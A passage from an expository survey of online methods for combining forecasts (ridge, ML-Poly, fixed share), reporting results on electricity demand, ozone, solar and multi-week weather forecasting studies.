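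Ridge's error fell by 13 percent between the first row and the last, even though the record shrank from 81 days per model to less than two. Estimation error grew, taking ridge's mean squared error from 3 percent to 35 percent above that of the best linear weights, but the best weights improved by more than enough to offset this. Discarding some models would have reduced the error further. Gaillard added models one at a time, choosing whichever helped most in hindsight, and found that ridge's error could fall below 530 MW with a suitable subset. The best size was between 15 and 90 models.

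With few models, ML-Poly matched or beat ridge. Ridge had the lower error with the boosted models and with the full set, where many forecasts are highly correlated and the best linear weights are clearly better than the best convex ones. The differences are again around 10 MW, so the ranking is less certain than the overall gain.

Gaillard also combined the ridge and ML-Poly forecasts, which were themselves combinations of all 133 models and had errors of 557 and 565 MW. A simple average of the two had an error of 541 MW, while learned weights gave about 548 MW, another instance of the forecast combination puzzle. When two forecasts are about equally accurate, learned weights can improve little on a simple average, even with thousands of half-hours of data.

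### Biases that the weights can remove

Weights that need not sum to one can remove a bias that the models share, as Stoltz showed by rescaling single ozone models. The worst model improved most, but better ones also improved. The best model's RMSE fell from 22.43 to 21.66, and that of a reference model built from the most common modelling choices fell from 24.01 to 22.43.

After rescaling, the best single model was almost as good as the best fixed convex combination of all 48 models, which had an RMSE of 21.45. Rescaling one model by a single number therefore gives part of the apparent gain from combining. Stoltz suggested rescaling every model before combining them but had not yet tried it.

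Bias explains only part of ridge's advantage on ozone. Individual weights ranged from roughly −10 to 8, so ridge was also using some models to cancel errors they shared with others.

The forecasts in the solar study have a clearer systematic bias. Five of the six centres provide the sunlight that the ground absorbs, whereas Thorey wanted the sunlight that arrives, which is about 1.18 times as much on average. The ratio varies with the reflectivity of the ground. A convex combination of absorbed-sunlight forecasts would therefore usually be too low. Ridge learns the conversion by itself, separately at each grid point, along with corrections for any other local error.

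The ECMWF reference forecast already predicts arriving sunlight, but rescaling it with discounted ridge reduced its RMSE from 78.0 to 68.0. Combining many forecasts lowered the RMSE to about 62. Almost two thirds of the total reduction in mean squared error came from correcting one forecast at each location.

The simple average in this study also used bias-corrected forecasts. Thorey adjusted each centre's forecasts with a linear formula fitted to the previous year and left out the Brazilian centre, whose forecasts were much less accurate. Ridge still beat that average by 7 to 8 percent, so bias correction alone doesn't explain the gain. Ridge also worked well with the Brazilian centre included. Leaving it out of the ridge combination lowered the RMSE by only 0.3 W/m², while leaving out the Korean centre, the most useful one, raised it by 1.6 W/m².

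Correcting each location separately leaves only 350 outcomes for learning each set of weights, whereas the ozone weights pool all the stations. But local weights can recover detail that the original forecasts are too coarse to contain, and Thorey's combined maps had patterns of sunlight almost as fine as the satellite's. The largest errors were in the Alps and the Pyrenees. There the models describe the terrain poorly, and the ground's reflectivity changes more over the year, so a slowly learned factor is often out of date.

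### Using forecasts of related quantities

A regression can also use forecasts of something other than the outcome. In *Online Hierarchical Forecasting for Power Consumption Data*, Brégère and Huard (2020) forecast the electricity demand of 1,545 British households. They split the households into seven regions and also into 16 groups with similar habits. They then forecast demand for each region, each group, every non-empty region–group combination and the total, which makes 129 series. Each series has one base forecast, and its combined forecast is a weighted sum of all 129 base forecasts.

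An equal-weight average would make no sense here, because the forecasts are for groups ranging from a few households to all of them. Regression can still use, for example, the forecast for one region to help predict demand in a neighbouring one. Brégère and Huard first standardised the forecasts with data from an earlier year, so that a single penalty could suit series of very different sizes. Their ridge method is the VAW forecaster, which they call non-linear ridge. They also extended ML-Poly to allow negative weights.

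They tested the methods from May to July 2010, after ten days of learning. These are the mean squared errors, added up over all the series:

| Type of base forecast | No combination | Ridge | ML-Poly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive regression | 455.5 | 407.6 | 397.9 |
| Random forest | 528.1 | 459.3 | 470.9 |
| Autoregression | 736.4 | 690.7 | 690.1 |

Ridge reduced the error by 6 to 13 percent, and neither method was always better. The gains are notable because each series had 129 weights to learn and only 92 days of test data, or 4,416 half-hours. But the test covered only three months of late spring and summer, so it is unclear whether the weights would still work in winter, when heating changes demand.

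The combined forecasts for the regions may not add up to the forecast for the total. Brégère and Huard fix this by moving all the forecasts to the nearest set of values that does add up. If the total forecast is 100 and two regional forecasts are 60 and 46, the mismatch is 6, and the adjusted forecasts are 102, 58 and 44. The true values always add up, so this step cannot increase the total squared error. It lowered the error of the ridge forecasts by less than 1 percent for the additive regressions and by 2 percent for the random forests, which Brégère and Huard fitted more independently of one another.

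### When the best weights drift

The ozone data give the strongest evidence that the best weights change. Discounting old data reduced ridge's RMSE by 6 percent, almost to that of the best fixed linear weights, but reduced the convex method's by less than 1 percent. Choosing the best linear weights for each day in hindsight would give an RMSE of 11.99. That figure is low partly because of overfitting, since 48 weights are fitted to at most 241 readings, but changing the weights could still reduce the RMSE substantially.

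A discounted lasso did slightly better than discounted ridge, with an RMSE of 19.31 against 19.45, and dropped about 20 of the 48 models each day, though Stoltz again chose the parameters in hindsight. Stoltz also reports that preliminary results for a whole year showed even larger gains over the best model and the best convex weights than the summer data did.

Stoltz applied fixed share to the French electricity data from 2007 and 2008. This method works like exponential weighting but gives every model a minimum share of the weight after each step, so a model that has done badly for months can regain its weight quickly. In hindsight, the best sequence of single models, with at most 50 switches in 15,360 half-hours, would have had an error of 534 MW, compared with 658 MW for the best fixed convex weights.

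In practice, fixed share captured only part of that gain. With parameters chosen from past errors, the slides give errors of 629 MW for fixed share and 637 MW for exponential weighting. Stoltz's earlier survey of the same data gives 599 MW and 654 MW. The benefit of tracking changes is therefore about 1 percent or about 8 percent, depending on which calculation is right.

The timing of the gain matters for day-ahead forecasting. In the survey, fixed share was much better than the best fixed convex weights between noon and 9 p.m., soon after the daily update, and perhaps slightly worse between 6 a.m. and noon. Weights that react quickly to the latest errors soon go out of date. Thorey's slower-reacting weights kept their advantage in forecasts up to 42 hours ahead.

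Gaillard's results suggest that drift can matter less than this. Over those 244 days, ridge's weights on the three original models settled while ML-Poly's kept moving, yet the two methods had similar errors. Following the changes therefore seems to have brought little benefit.

### Forecasts several weeks ahead

Outcomes are scarce again at longer forecast horizons. A forecast of one season's temperature, issued once a year, produces one outcome a year. Weather centres, unlike economic surveys, can lengthen the record by running a recent model on past dates. These hindcasts also reduce one source of drift, because the model changes less often than it did in real time.

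Gonzalez, Brayshaw and Ziel (2021), in *A new approach to extended-range multi-model forecasting*, used hindcasts from the ECMWF and the US National Centers for Environmental Prediction to forecast weekly electricity demand and wind power in European countries up to five weeks ahead. The hindcasts start twice a week, and the evaluation covers 2002 to 2010. They combined the forecasts with exponentiated gradient and Bernstein online aggregation rather than ridge regression. Both methods start from equal weights, and the latter adapts its learning rate as the data arrive.

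The combinations use up to 21 inputs. Twelve come from the two weather models, including several quantiles of each model's set of forecasts. The other nine come from past weather, such as the usual range for the time of year and the previous week's value. The method fits separate weights for each quantile of the final forecast, so it produces a full probability distribution.

The learned weights made the probability forecasts 5 to 15 percent more accurate than standard combinations with constant weights. Adding inputs from past weather contributed to this improvement in many cases. Several weeks ahead, a weather model may be little better than the seasonal norm, so a method that can move weight between the two has an advantage over one that only averages weather models.

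The weights took about two years to settle, or around 200 forecasts covering about 100 separate weeks of outcomes. Gonzalez and colleagues had enough data for that, but a forecaster with one outcome a year would need about a century to collect as many. Learning separate weights for each season or location is therefore impractical without hindcasts or some way of pooling the data.

Gonzalez and colleagues also removed each weather model's average bias before combining, and adjusted its spread to match past weather. The correction for each year used all the other years, including later ones, which would not be available to a forecaster in real time. It benefits every combination in the comparison, but it also removes much of the shared bias that a regression could otherwise correct when its weights need not sum to one. After this correction, ridge would have to gain mainly from differences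 between the models' errors, and two weather models provide few of these.
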